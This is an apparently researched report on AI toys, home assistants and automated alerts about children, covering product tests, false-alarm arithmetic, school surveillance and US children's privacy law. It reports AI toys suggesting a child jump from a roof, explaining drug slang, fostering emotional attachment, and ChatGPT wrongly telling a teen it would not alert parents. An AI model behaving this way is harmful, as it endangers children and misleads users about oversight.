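The effect of monitors on parents' anxiety is less clear. In a 2017 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, Christopher Bonafide and two colleagues warned that alarms from consumer monitors could frighten the parents of healthy babies and lead to needless hospital visits and tests. But a graph showing a quiet night could also help a parent sleep. Researchers would struggle to separate the two effects with a simple survey, because parents who are already anxious are probably more likely to buy a monitor.

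### What a product test can show about AI toys

In January, Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that rates media and technology for families, published the best-known assessment of AI toys, *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The group's researchers talked to three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, through test accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. They asked set questions, played freely, and read the privacy policies. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children.

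Some of the toys' responses were alarming. A tester on an eight-year-old's account told Miko 3 about jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The toy suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe. On a six-year-old's account, Bondu explained the drug slang "420". Bondu responded well to several statements about self-harm and flagged them for the parents, but it also gave guidance about dangerous household chemicals without flagging that.

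The toys also encouraged attachment. When a tester worried about overuse, Bondu said it was "real as your friend". It also sent several follow-up messages when the tester ignored it. Miko 3 agreed when a tester asked whether they could talk all night. Only 22% of the parents in Common Sense Media's national poll wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% said they did not.

The toys' reports to parents were also poor. Their conclusions about a child's development or interests were based on conversations with a single toy. A child who keeps asking about dinosaurs may love them, or may have learned that the toy answers dinosaur questions well. The highlights also left out much of what the testers had discussed, so a parent relying on them would have had a narrow and sometimes misleading picture.

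Common Sense Media recommends no AI toys for children aged five and under, and caution for those aged 6 to 12. The transcripts are strong evidence of what these toys can say. A single answer about jumping off a roof shows that a safety filter failed, however rare such answers are. The 27% figure is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary child hears, because the testers deliberately raised sensitive topics. For example, they confessed a crush to Miko 3, which few six-year-olds would do.

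The group reads too much into the difference between its test and its poll. Only 4% of polled parents whose children use AI toys said that the toy had said something inappropriate, and the assessment concludes that the true rate is much higher. But the 27% from the test is a share of outputs, so it can't be compared directly with a share of parents who noticed a problem. A toy could fail on a quarter of the hard questions in a test and hardly ever fail during a week of songs and jokes. Parents probably do miss some inappropriate remarks, since a third of them weren't sure whether the toy had made any, but the two percentages can't show how many they miss.

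A product test also can't measure effects on children. Many parents expected AI toys to cut into traditional play, and the assessment states, "Our testing confirmed this concern," but tests by adults can't show how a toy changes children's play. Researchers would have to compare similar children with and without the toy and record how they play over several months. Such a study could find harm, benefit or no difference, and it would take much longer than a product test. Parents deciding what to buy this month have good reason to use the test, as long as they read it as a safety inspection.

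### Monitoring that gives a child more freedom

Some evidence now suggests that monitoring can give disabled children more freedom. For *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (October 2026), Xiang, Jiang and colleagues interviewed five Chinese mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 and analysed social media posts, 47 of which described smart-home use by families who mentioned autism.

One boy had little sense of danger near traffic but insisted on going out alone, and shouted "Mom, don't follow me!" when he saw his mother behind him. When he wore a location watch, she could stay further back and still find or call him. Another mother went to see a film after her daughter fell asleep. When a device reported that the girl had left her bedroom, the mother spoke to her, then appeared on video, and drove home.

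Xiang and colleagues call this "monitored independence". The child gains some distance or time alone, and the parent can still see what is happening and step in. It worked only because the parent was paying attention and could reach the child.

The devices also took a good deal of work. Four of the five mothers described trouble getting their children to wear a watch. One boy's watch vibrated so often while his mother was calling that he hit it, took it off and threw it on the sofa, which also stopped the tracking. Another mother had to calm her son when the speaker misunderstood him, work out what he meant, and rephrase it in words the speaker could recognize. One girl heard a robot vacuum announce that it had no water, so she poured a cupful over it to help and short-circuited it. One of her relatives had the technical skill to turn a smart toothbrush's instructions into a song she would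 tolerate, but most families don't have a relative who can do that.

The children had opinions about being watched, though they couldn't always put them into words. One boy would turn his back on the camera, cover it or demand that his mother switch it off, which she sometimes did. The mother of the boy who wanted to walk alone had him wear the watch only outside and at school, and kept cameras out of the bedroom and bathroom. A third family kept its cameras covered or disabled until it needed them.

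These accounts make it plausible that monitoring can expand what a child can do, but they can't show how often it does. The mothers volunteered, and Xiang and colleagues did not interview the children or compare these families with others who managed without the devices. The most useful functions were also narrow: locating a child outdoors, making a call, and sending an alert from a bedroom at night.

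### Claims that nobody has tested over the years

There is no long-term evidence for the confident claims that critics and sellers make about children who grow up with AI assistants and toys. Critics warn that constant recording will make children less imaginative, less honest when they are alone, or too used to surveillance to object to it as adults. They also fear that an agreeable toy will make real friends seem like hard work. Sellers suggest that AI toys help children learn, and that monitored babies and children are safer. There is also no long-term evidence that monitored independence leads to unmonitored independence later.

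Children change their behaviour when they believe someone is observing them, and some confide in smart speakers, so an effect on what they say at home seems likely enough to take seriously. The worry that a toy will damage a child's friendships years later is less plausible, because it depends on several further steps that nobody has shown.

Good evidence will be slow to arrive. Toys built on language models have been on sale for only about three years, so a child who received one of the first at age four is now about seven. Products also change faster than children grow up. Hello Barbie could only choose among replies that people had written in advance, so even from a perfect ten-year study of its owners, we would learn little about a toy that can talk about anything. Families who buy such devices also differ from families who don't, in income and probably in how much they worry, which makes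 it hard to isolate the effects of the devices.

Researchers could answer smaller questions much sooner, such as whether children hold back once they understand that a parent can read their conversations. They could give the same toy to a few hundred families, have half of the toys regularly tell the child that a parent can read the conversations, and compare what the two groups of children talk about after a month. The result would matter to any parent deciding whether to read the transcripts.

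## How reliable are automated alerts about a child, and do they help?

When serious danger is rare, most alerts about it will be false, even if the software is very accurate. Some parents first learn from an alert that their child may be at risk of suicide, and many say the alert brought them closer to the child. There is very little evidence on whether alerts make children safer, and an alert can endanger a child if the parent who receives it is violent.

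### How software decides to alert a parent

An alert starts with an event, such as a message, a search or a few seconds of video. A classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) or a language model scores how likely the event is to be serious. If the score is above a threshold, the system notifies the parent or sends the event to a person to check first.

Chatbot companies already alert parents about teenagers in distress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), when its systems detect that a teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team reviews the case and contacts the parent if it sees signs of acute distress. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a person checks every chat the software flags. If the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway. Both companies accept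 some false alarms to miss fewer emergencies.

Three measures describe how accurate such a system is:

- Sensitivity is the share of serious events that trigger an alert.
- Specificity is the share of harmless events that don't.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

A company can estimate the first two by testing its software on examples that experts have labelled. The third, the chance that an alert is true, also depends on how common serious events are in a particular home, so alerts from the same software can be right much more often for one family than for another. The third is also what a parent most needs to know.

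### Why most alerts about rare dangers are wrong

Suppose the assistant in Ella and Tom's invented home scores 200 events a day, or 73,000 a year. One event in 10,000 is serious, or about 7.3 a year. The assistant detects 90% of serious events (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless ones (a specificity of 99.9%).

Correct alerts: 7.3 × 0.9 = about 6.6 a year

False alarms: 73,000 × 0.001 = about 73 a year

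Positive predictive value: 6.6 / (6.6 + 73) = about 8%

The parents get about 80 alerts a year, or three every two weeks. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, roughly eleven in twelve are wrong, because harmless events outnumber serious ones by about 10,000 to one.

The company could move the threshold. The figures below are also invented, but any such system has to make this kind of trade-off.

| Threshold | Serious events caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Serious events missed a year | Alerts that are correct |
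|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 730 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 73 | 0.7 | 8% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 7 | 3.7 | 33% |

With the low threshold, the parents get two false alarms a day and will probably stop reading the alerts. With the high threshold, they can take each alert seriously, but the assistant misses half of the serious events.

A larger share of alerts are correct when the danger is common. If a child with epilepsy has a seizure every week, the medium setting would detect about 47 of the 52 seizures in a year and produce about 73 false alarms, so 39% of the alerts would be correct. This is another reason the case for monitoring is stronger for a child with a known condition than for children in general.

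Human review also helps. If a reviewer discarded nine in ten false alarms and one in twenty correct alerts, nearly half of the alerts that reached Ella's parents would be correct. However, the reviewer, a stranger, would see about 80 moments from the family's private life each year, most of them harmless.

### False alarms in schools

Some of the best real-world figures come from American schools, where thousands of districts use software to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such software. Ten said they use AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said they have a human team that checks the results. Twelve said they monitor pupils around the clock, so their software also covers what children write at home.

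Companies that make alert software rarely publish their false-alarm rates. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, which uses a program called Gaggle (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. The rest were not necessarily emergencies, and the records can't show how many pupils in danger Gaggle missed.

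Some of the Lawrence errors were minor. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". Gaggle also wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's pictures, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Gaggle had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only students with their own copies could show that Gaggle was wrong.

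A wrong alert can do far more damage when it reaches the police. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl's friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A more accurate transcript would not have protected the girl, because she had written those words, but the adults needed to read the surrounding conversation. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

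Camera alerts can cause similar problems. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI system in one district identified six real firearms, while a similar system elsewhere mistook a bag of chips for a weapon. According to *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a blog post by Bureau of AI, a person correctly judged the second alert to be false and school officials cancelled it within about two minutes, but armed police came anyway. Four students allege in a lawsuit that officers handcuffed and searched them.

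Schools also have a case for the software. Lawrence officials say it has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and if even a few were real, it may have saved lives. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which authorities hospitalised a pupil for an involuntary mental health examination. That number doesn't show how many of the pupils were in danger or whether the examination helped them. Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, a copy of an Associated Press story, cites a 2023 report by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

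At home, an alert usually goes to a parent instead of the police, so a mistake will usually harm the child less. That may change, because Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its chatbot suggests an imminent risk of suicide, and OpenAI has said it is working out when to do the same.

### Alerts that never arrive

*ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, tested whether parents who have turned on alerts can safely take silence as good news. The Institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each one to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert, even though testers posing as four troubled teenagers talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour.

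OpenAI disputed the findings. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the company said that linking two accounts can take several hours because it checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the link is complete. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours that OpenAI says alerts need, so the delay could explain why those accounts produced no alerts, but it can't explain the missing alerts from accounts linked for longer.

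The headline figure of two alerts from 450 prompts is harder to interpret. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of those prompts warranted crisis help, but all 450 came from one account, so a system that sends one alert about self-harm and one about eating, then leaves the matter to the parent, would produce the same result. The slow response on an earlier account is more worrying, because its two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

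The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one message is. That may be right, but the new accounts were free and the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so conversation history wasn't the only difference. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written before the test results, noted that outsiders don't know how often the system fails to send an alert when it should. Testing a dozen or so accounts can show that the system sometimes fails, but it can't show how often.

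ChatGPT also told one tester that it would not contact parents, although notifications were on for that account. A teenager who believed this might confide something she would otherwise have kept private, then learn that her mother had received an alert about it.

A home assistant's alerts may depend on a written description of what its camera sees, so it can also miss a danger when that description is wrong or incomplete. In The Verge's review, *Gemini for home google nest camera hands on*, the reviewer's husband left the house carrying a shotgun, and Gemini for Home described it as a garden tool. The reviewer then brandished a large knife at the camera. The descriptions mentioned chopping or carving but never a knife, so an alert that searched for the word "knife" would have missed it.

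Most of the real-time alerts in that test were accurate, and some of the errors were harmless, such as mistaking a dog for a fox. But the daily summary for Halloween said the reviewer's daughter was there when she wasn't. A parent looking for a child could stop because of such a mistake. 9to5Google reported a similar error, in which Gemini began calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through the job. Two homes are too few to establish an error rate, and Google keeps updating the software, but the shotgun example shows that the camera can fail to identify an object that is important to a family.

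### What parents reported after a suicide-risk alert

*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether alerts help families. The researchers surveyed American parents who paid for MMGuardian, an app that scans a child's text messages, web browsing and popular social media apps. All had recently received an alert that their child might be at risk of suicide. The final sample included 217 parents, whose children were 14 on average.

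About 32% of the surveyed parents said they first learned of a possible risk of suicide or self-harm from the alert. This is the strongest evidence for such alerts, because many young people hide these thoughts. In earlier research that Burke and colleagues cite, 35% to 43% of young people who had hurt themselves or had suicidal thoughts said they had never told their parents. About 70% of the surveyed parents saw the alert within five minutes.

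Most parents responded in ways the researchers considered helpful. They commonly told the child that they loved them and tried to learn more, and about three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts. About a third took steps such as locking away dangerous items. But nearly a third restricted the child's phone or other devices, which a teenager could easily see as punishment for being unhappy.

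About 72% of parents said the alert brought them closer to their child, while about a quarter said it had harmed the child's trust in them. Both can happen in the same family, as when a mother feels closer to her son after a long talk but he wonders what else the app has been reading.

The study has several limits, most of which may make alerts look better than they are. Only parents answered, usually within days, so the study does not show whether their children also felt closer or what happened to the relationship later. It had no comparison group of parents who learned about the risk in some other way. The parents who volunteered were probably more interested in mental health than most, and 84% were women.

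The researchers also excluded parents who felt no concern after reading the alert. These parents were 73 of the 290 people who completed most of the survey, or about a quarter. That share probably understates how often parents dismiss alerts, because an earlier screening question had already asked for parents who were concerned. The exclusion made sense for a study of how parents react to a perceived risk, but it removed many of the likely false alarms, so the 72% figure doesn't measure what happens when an alert is wrong.

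MMGuardian deliberately makes its alerts very sensitive, and slang or messages about somebody else set off some of them. On average, parents had received about 15 suicide-risk alerts since subscribing, and one had received 200. The algorithm is secret and no independent researchers have validated it, so its sensitivity and positive predictive value are unknown. The company's count of more than 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk therefore can't show how many children were in danger. The alerts would probably be less accurate in an average home, because about two-thirds of the children in the study were already receiving mental health treatment.

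### When an uncertain alert is worth sending

A simple calculation shows why the right threshold differs from one danger to another. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, B the good that a correct alert does, and C the harm that a false one does. Sending the alert does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

If a correct alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, the system should send any alert that has more than about a 5% chance (1/21) of being right. For suicide, the ratio could be much larger than 20, which supports OpenAI's and Meta's decision to accept false alarms. For a bad mood or a quarrel with a friend, the ratio is small, because the child can usually wait and may tell her parents herself. Alerts about ordinary unhappiness would need to be right most of the time to be worth sending, and nothing suggests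 that they would be.

Nobody has good figures for B or C, but the evidence suggests what affects them. A correct alert does more good if the parent didn't already know about the problem, can respond calmly and can find professional help. A false alert may only lead to an awkward conversation, or the child's parents may take away her phone. It could also make her less willing to tell them about a real problem later, an effect that Burke and colleagues say still needs research. The harm also grows with repetition. A child may laugh about having to explain a song lyric once, but if it keeps happening, she will probably stop typing lyrics.

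### When the parent is the danger

The calculation assumes that a correct alert helps the child. If a father is violent, telling him that his daughter has talked about self-harm may lead him to punish her. In that case even a correct alert harms her, so B is negative and lowering the error rate doesn't help.

One of the Institute's four invented teenagers was in this position. Amara was 14, her mother had died, and she lived with an abusive father. A tester writing as Amara said her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alerts as failures for all four teenagers, and Amara did need an adult's help urgently, but notifying her father could have made her situation worse.

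An OpenAI representative asked Tech Times UK to imagine the company linking a teenager to the wrong parent or, worse, to "a bad actor". OpenAI's identity checks may keep out a stranger, but an abusive father would pass them because he is the father.

According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. She can end the link at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent, which may make her afraid to do it. The page lists no exception for a teenager whose home is unsafe. One protection is that a safety alert names only the type of concern and leaves out the conversation, so a father would learn that his daughter had talked about self-harm but not that she had written about him.

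Adults get more choice than teenagers about who is alerted. OpenAI's *Introducing trusted contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that lets an adult choose who may be told about a serious self-harm concern. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person and encourages the user to contact them first. A teenager with a violent father and a kind aunt might benefit from this choice more than most adults would.

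An accurate alert can cause harm even if the parent isn't violent. School staff in Vancouver, Washington, may have learned from monitored writing that at least six students were gay, transgender or questioning their gender, according to an Associated Press report published by Newsday. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate said that one student's family found out the student was LGBTQ+ because Gaggle had sent an alert about self-harm. That is a second-hand account of one case, but the risk may be fairly common among children who trigger such alerts. In the MMGuardian study, parents described 29 of the 217 children as transgender or gender diverse, and that count includes only children whose parents already knew.

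How often alerts reach an abusive parent is unknown. Surveys of parents are unlikely to show it, since a violent father has little reason to take part or to report that he reacted badly. The problem is harder to avoid with a home assistant than with a chatbot, because a teenager can decline to link her ChatGPT account to a parent's but has no such choice about a speaker in the kitchen. Whoever set up the speaker usually receives its alerts.

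## What does United States law require?

The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), usually requires a company to get a parent's permission before it collects personal information online from a child under 13. The parent can later inspect that information or have it deleted. COPPA doesn't cover teenagers or limit what parents themselves record or read. State laws fill some of these gaps, mainly for teenagers' data, voiceprints, face templates and recorded conversations.

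### Which companies COPPA covers

Congress passed COPPA in 1998 and left the details to the FTC, which published the current version of its rule for operators in April 2025 (FTC, 2025). An operator is a company that runs a commercial website or online service and collects or keeps personal information about its users. It must follow the rule if its service is directed to children, or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child.

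The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by considering its subject matter, characters, music and advertising, along with evidence about who uses it. The 2025 amendments added examples of that evidence, such as marketing plans and user reviews. A talking plush rabbit for six-year-olds would easily qualify. The children's mode of an assistant made for adults can qualify too, because the rule applies to parts of a service. A service that attracts children but doesn't mainly target them may ask every user's age and apply the protections only to those under 13.

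An assistant sold to adults for the whole household is usually a general-audience service. Its maker has no duty to investigate how old its users are, and COPPA applies only once the maker knows that a particular user is a child. This gives companies some reason not to find out, because a company that never asks about children may have fewer duties than one that does, even if both record the same children.

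### Notice, consent and the parent's rights

A company that COPPA covers must first send the parent a notice of what it wants to collect, how it will use the information and who else would receive it. It must then get verifiable parental consent, which means permission given through a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person giving it is the child's parent. The rule lists nine methods, including a signed form, a card transaction, a video call with trained staff, and a comparison of the parent's face with a photo ID. If the company won't disclose the information to anyone else, an email or text message with a follow-up step is enough.

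These methods are better at keeping out children than at identifying parents. A credit card suggests that an adult gave permission, but that adult could be a mother's new partner rather than a parent. One organisation that certifies children's services objected that children under 13 can now get debit cards. The FTC replied that the organisation had cited no data for that age group.

After consenting, a parent can ask what kinds of information the company collects, review the information itself, stop further collection and demand deletion. If she refuses further collection, the company may end the service. The company can't make a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires. The FTC treats this as an outright ban, so it applies even if a parent consents.

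### The Alexa case

In 2023, the government accused Amazon of violating several of these duties with Alexa. The case followed a 2019 complaint by advocacy groups, according to EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023). More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which contained their names, birth dates and genders and were linked to a parent's profile. Alexa saved each request made after the wake word as both an audio file and a written transcript.

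According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's recordings forever by default, although the rule allowed it to keep them only as long as reasonably necessary. When parents asked for deletion, Amazon deleted files from some databases but kept transcripts elsewhere, still tied to the child's account. The FTC said this misled parents about their right to delete. The complaint made similar claims about location data, a problem Amazon knew about in early 2018 and didn't fully fix until early 2022. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings, and many of them had no business need for it.

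Amazon denied breaking the law. According to ZDNET, it said it kept children's recordings to improve Alexa's speech recognition, since children speak differently from adults. This reason has some merit, because extra training on children's speech greatly reduced errors in the tests described earlier, and recognition errors make a child's record less accurate. But it doesn't explain why Amazon needed to keep every recording forever, or why it kept transcripts that parents had asked it to delete.

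Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. A federal court ordered the company to delete child profiles that have been unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The order also bars Amazon from using voice recordings, location data or children's information to create or improve a product after a customer has told it to delete that data.

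Because Amazon settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The penalty was small for Amazon, equal to about 23 minutes of its roughly $575 billion in sales that year. The duties to delete data probably matter more because they limit what Amazon can gain from keeping it.

### What changed in April 2026

The amended rule took effect in June 2025, but most companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply. The table lists the changes that matter most for home assistants.

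| Subject | Earlier rule | Amended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voiceprints and face templates | Not listed as personal information | Listed, so a company needs a parent's consent to collect them |
| Disclosure to third parties | A parent could refuse it | The company must get separate consent, unless the disclosure is integral to the service |
| Retention | Only as long as reasonably necessary | The same limit, an explicit ban on indefinite retention, and a published policy with a deletion timeframe |
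| Security | Reasonable procedures | A written security programme as well, with risk assessments at least once a year |
| Voice recordings for a single request | A 2017 FTC policy allowed them without consent | The rule itself contains the exception |

The rule covers any biometric identifier, such as a voiceprint, that "can be used" to recognize someone. Industry groups wanted it to cover a voiceprint only if a company uses it to identify someone. The FTC kept the broader wording, reasoning that the narrower version would let companies collect sensitive data now and find a use for it later.

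The security programme addresses failures like the open control panel at the toy company Bondu. A company must test its safeguards, get written assurances from others who handle the data and name an employee to run the programme. Under the rule, the company chooses safeguards that suit its size and the sensitivity of the data.

### Voice recordings that need no consent

Under the voice exception, a company can answer a child's spoken request without a parent's consent if it collects only the audio file, uses it only to respond to that request, discloses it to nobody and deletes it immediately afterwards. It must also describe this practice in its online privacy notice.

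The exception suits a six-year-old who asks for a song, but it fits newer assistants badly. An assistant that activates by mistake records a child who made no request. If it saves a note in its memory about what the child said, that is a further use of the child's words. If it compares the child's voice with stored voiceprints, it probably handles a second kind of personal information, which would also take it outside the exception. The FTC didn't directly discuss voiceprint comparison, but it refused to extend the exception to face images or to biometric data that a company promptly deletes.

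The FTC first proposed to count all "data derived from voice data" as biometric identifiers but dropped the phrase as too broad, so an ordinary transcript is not a biometric identifier. It still counts as personal information if the company collected the words online from the child and combined them with an identifier, such as her name or a device number, and Alexa's transcripts would have met that test.

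### Training AI on what children say

According to the FTC, disclosing a child's information to a third party to train or develop AI is never integral to a service. The company must therefore get the parent's separate permission for it, and can't make the child's access to the service depend on the answer. The mother of Tom, the six-year-old in the invented home, can let him use a speaker but refuse to let its maker send his recordings to an AI laboratory.

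That protection doesn't apply when a company trains its own model on its own recordings, because the company discloses nothing to a third party. It must still tell parents how it uses the information, get ordinary consent and set a date for deletion. But the FTC accepts improving a service as a purpose a company can state, so the consent a child needs to use the speaker at all could also cover training. The ban on collecting more than an activity needs may limit this, but the FTC declined to say which uses go too far, so a parent can't easily tell.

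### Conclusions that nobody told the company

COPPA covers inferences about a child only if they are based on information collected from the child. A consumer group wanted the rule to cover everything a company infers about a child. The FTC agreed that such data can be sensitive, but concluded that Congress had regulated only what companies collect from a child.

In the invented week, the assistant drew its wrong conclusions about Ella's friendship and Tom's stomach partly from their mother's calendar and shopping list. Even a careful company would struggle to say which parts of these conclusions came from a child. The rule would more likely protect an inference based only on Ella's own requests to a child account, because it covers information about a child that a company collects from that child and combines with an identifier.

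### Retention, and Amazon's disclosure

The FTC rejected several commenters' requests to allow indefinite retention in special cases, such as saved game scores or products with lifetime subscriptions. A company may keep a child's information after a subscription ends only for a fixed period, and only if it has a business need and discloses this in its policy. Even a seemingly harmless note in a child's account, such as "Tom dislikes fish", therefore needs a deletion date.

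The ban also affects parents who want to keep everything. When Amazon settled, a federal prosecutor said some parents might like to save recordings for sentimental reasons and should have that choice. Some commenters later asked the FTC to let companies keep data whenever a parent directs them to, but the FTC saw no need to change its proposal. A parent who wants to keep a recording of her four-year-old for twenty years is safer saving her own copy.

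Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) is dated April 22, the day most companies had to start complying with the new duties. In its passage on retention, Amazon says it keeps children's information for as long as the relevant purposes require, as the law permits or requires, or as it has otherwise told the parent. This is close to the old standard. The rule now also requires a timeframe for deletion, which the passage does not include.

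Amazon's children's disclosure doesn't state when the company will delete a child's recordings. It also omits the names of outside recipients, which a company's online notice must now include. These omissions don't prove that Amazon is breaking the rule. The disclosure refers readers to Amazon's general Privacy Notice, and the FTC lets companies divide a long notice into linked sections, so a deletion timeframe could appear elsewhere.

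The disclosure is clearer about families who haven't given permission. For certain Alexa features, Amazon may process a child's voice recordings to respond, but says it won't store them. This practice closely follows the voice exception.

### Checking a user's age

A company may need to collect personal information, such as a face image, to find out whether a user is a child. COPPA normally requires a parent's consent before a company collects a child's information, but the company can't know whether it needs consent until it has checked the user's age. In February 2026, the FTC promised in its *COPPA* policy statement not to enforce the rule against general-audience services, or services that don't mainly target children, for collecting information solely to determine age. The promise doesn't cover a toy made for six-year-olds.

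The promise applies only if a company uses the information solely to check age, deletes it promptly, protects it, explains the practice in its privacy policy and chooses a method that is likely to be reasonably accurate. The company must also follow the rest of the rule. The statement covers tools that estimate age as well as tools that verify it, so it would presumably cover a smart speaker that judges whether a voice belongs to a child.

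If an age check identifies a user as 11, the company has actual knowledge of her age and must treat her as a child. A company might therefore still prefer not to check, even though the FTC's policy statement removes a legal obstacle to doing so. The statement, which the FTC approved by two votes to none, is also temporary. The FTC intends to review the COPPA rule itself, and Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026) notes that the review would address age verification more broadly.

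### Apitor and Roku

In September 2025, the FTC brought a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. Android users had to turn on location sharing to use its app. According to the FTC, the app contained another company's code, called JPush, which sent children's precise locations to that company's servers. The company could use the locations for any purpose, including advertising, and Apitor hadn't told parents or asked for their consent.

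The case shows that a toy company is responsible for code it didn't write. A federal court entered the settlement as an order, according to the Justice Department's *Stipulated Court Order Resolves Allegations that Chinese Toy Maker Apitor Technology Co*. Apitor must make sure outside code complies with COPPA and delete the data it collected illegally unless parents now consent. It will probably pay nothing, because the order suspends the $500,000 penalty unless Apitor lied about being unable to afford it. Many makers of cheap AI toys may also be unable to afford a fine, so the threat of one may not deter them much.

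States also bring cases. Michigan sued Roku, which makes streaming devices and television software, under COPPA in April 2025. Florida sued Roku that October, in what Holland & Knight (2025) calls the first major case under the Florida Digital Bill of Rights. Florida alleged that Roku collected and sold children's viewing habits, voice recordings and precise locations without proper notice or consent (Regulatory Oversight, *Florida AG and Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Enforcement Action*, 2026).

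Florida and Roku settled on June 26, 2026, with no fine and no finding of wrongdoing. According to the Florida Attorney General, Roku agreed to give parents more control over their children's streaming, at an estimated engineering cost of $25 million, and expects to introduce the changes nationwide within a year. The Alexa penalty was the same amount, but Roku's figure is an estimate of what it will spend on its own product. The nationwide changes may also help families in states that never sued.

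Florida's statute is unusually relevant to home assistants. It covers certain companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, including those that run cloud-connected smart speakers. It bars them from using a device's microphone or camera for surveillance when the consumer isn't actively using those features, unless the consumer expressly authorises it. A parent who turns on all-day monitoring has probably given that authorisation.

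Settlements with video services have involved larger sums. Disney will pay $10 million over data collected from children who watched its videos on YouTube, according to the FTC. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* reports that TikTok agreed to pay $400 million in August 2026. The next month, a judge refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against TikTok, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). It is therefore too early to treat the $400 million as paid.

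### The law applied to three children

COPPA works best for a child with an account. Suppose Tom's mother creates a child profile for him on a speaker and enrols his voice. The company knows his age, so it needs her consent for the recordings and the voiceprint, and separate consent to give them to an advertiser or an outside AI developer. It must publish a timeframe for deleting the data, and she can inspect the data or have it deleted. Tom has no comparable rights, and the company doesn't have to tell him in words he understands that his mother can read his questions.

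Tom's friend Sam is in a weaker position when the family's camera films him on a visit. A video that contains a child's image is personal information under the COPPA rule, which defines collection as gathering such information from a child "by any means". But the company sold the camera to an adult, Ella and Tom's mother, so COPPA applies only if the company has actual knowledge that it is collecting information from a child. Its software may have written "another child" in the event description. The company could argue that a machine-written label isn't knowledge. The FTC could answer that a company that sells summaries of "kids' activities" knows it is recording children. The FTC's argument seems stronger for a product that labels and searches for children, but the rule's text doesn't settle the question.

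Even if COPPA applied, Ella's mother couldn't consent for Sam. The company would need permission from his own parents. COPPA covers information that companies collect online, and an industry group told the FTC that processing on the device itself falls outside it. A face template that never leaves the camera might therefore not be covered, although storing it there also keeps it away from the company's staff and servers.

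Ella is 15, and COPPA covers only children under 13. Its retention limit should still apply to information that a company collected from her before she turned 13, because the limit depends on her age at collection. For newer information, she can look to the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC also used against Ring and Cox Media Group. That ban helps if a company breaks its promises or treats her data unfairly, but it gives her no general right to see her profile and no say in whether her parents install a camera.

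### When the parent is the one watching

COPPA was a response to websites that collected information from children without their parents' knowledge. Requiring parental consent still makes sense for that problem, because a parent can usually judge a privacy notice better than a six-year-old can. With a home assistant, though, the parent who gives consent may also be the person who wants the recordings. In that case she can authorise the monitoring herself, so requiring her consent does not restrain it.

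The right to review has a similar effect, because a company must give a parent a way to see the personal information it collected from her child. A child who confides in a toy therefore has no privacy from her parents under COPPA. The rule also protects a company from liability if it discloses the information in good faith and follows reasonable procedures to confirm that the person asking is a parent. Like OpenAI's identity checks, those procedures would not stop an abusive parent from seeing the information.

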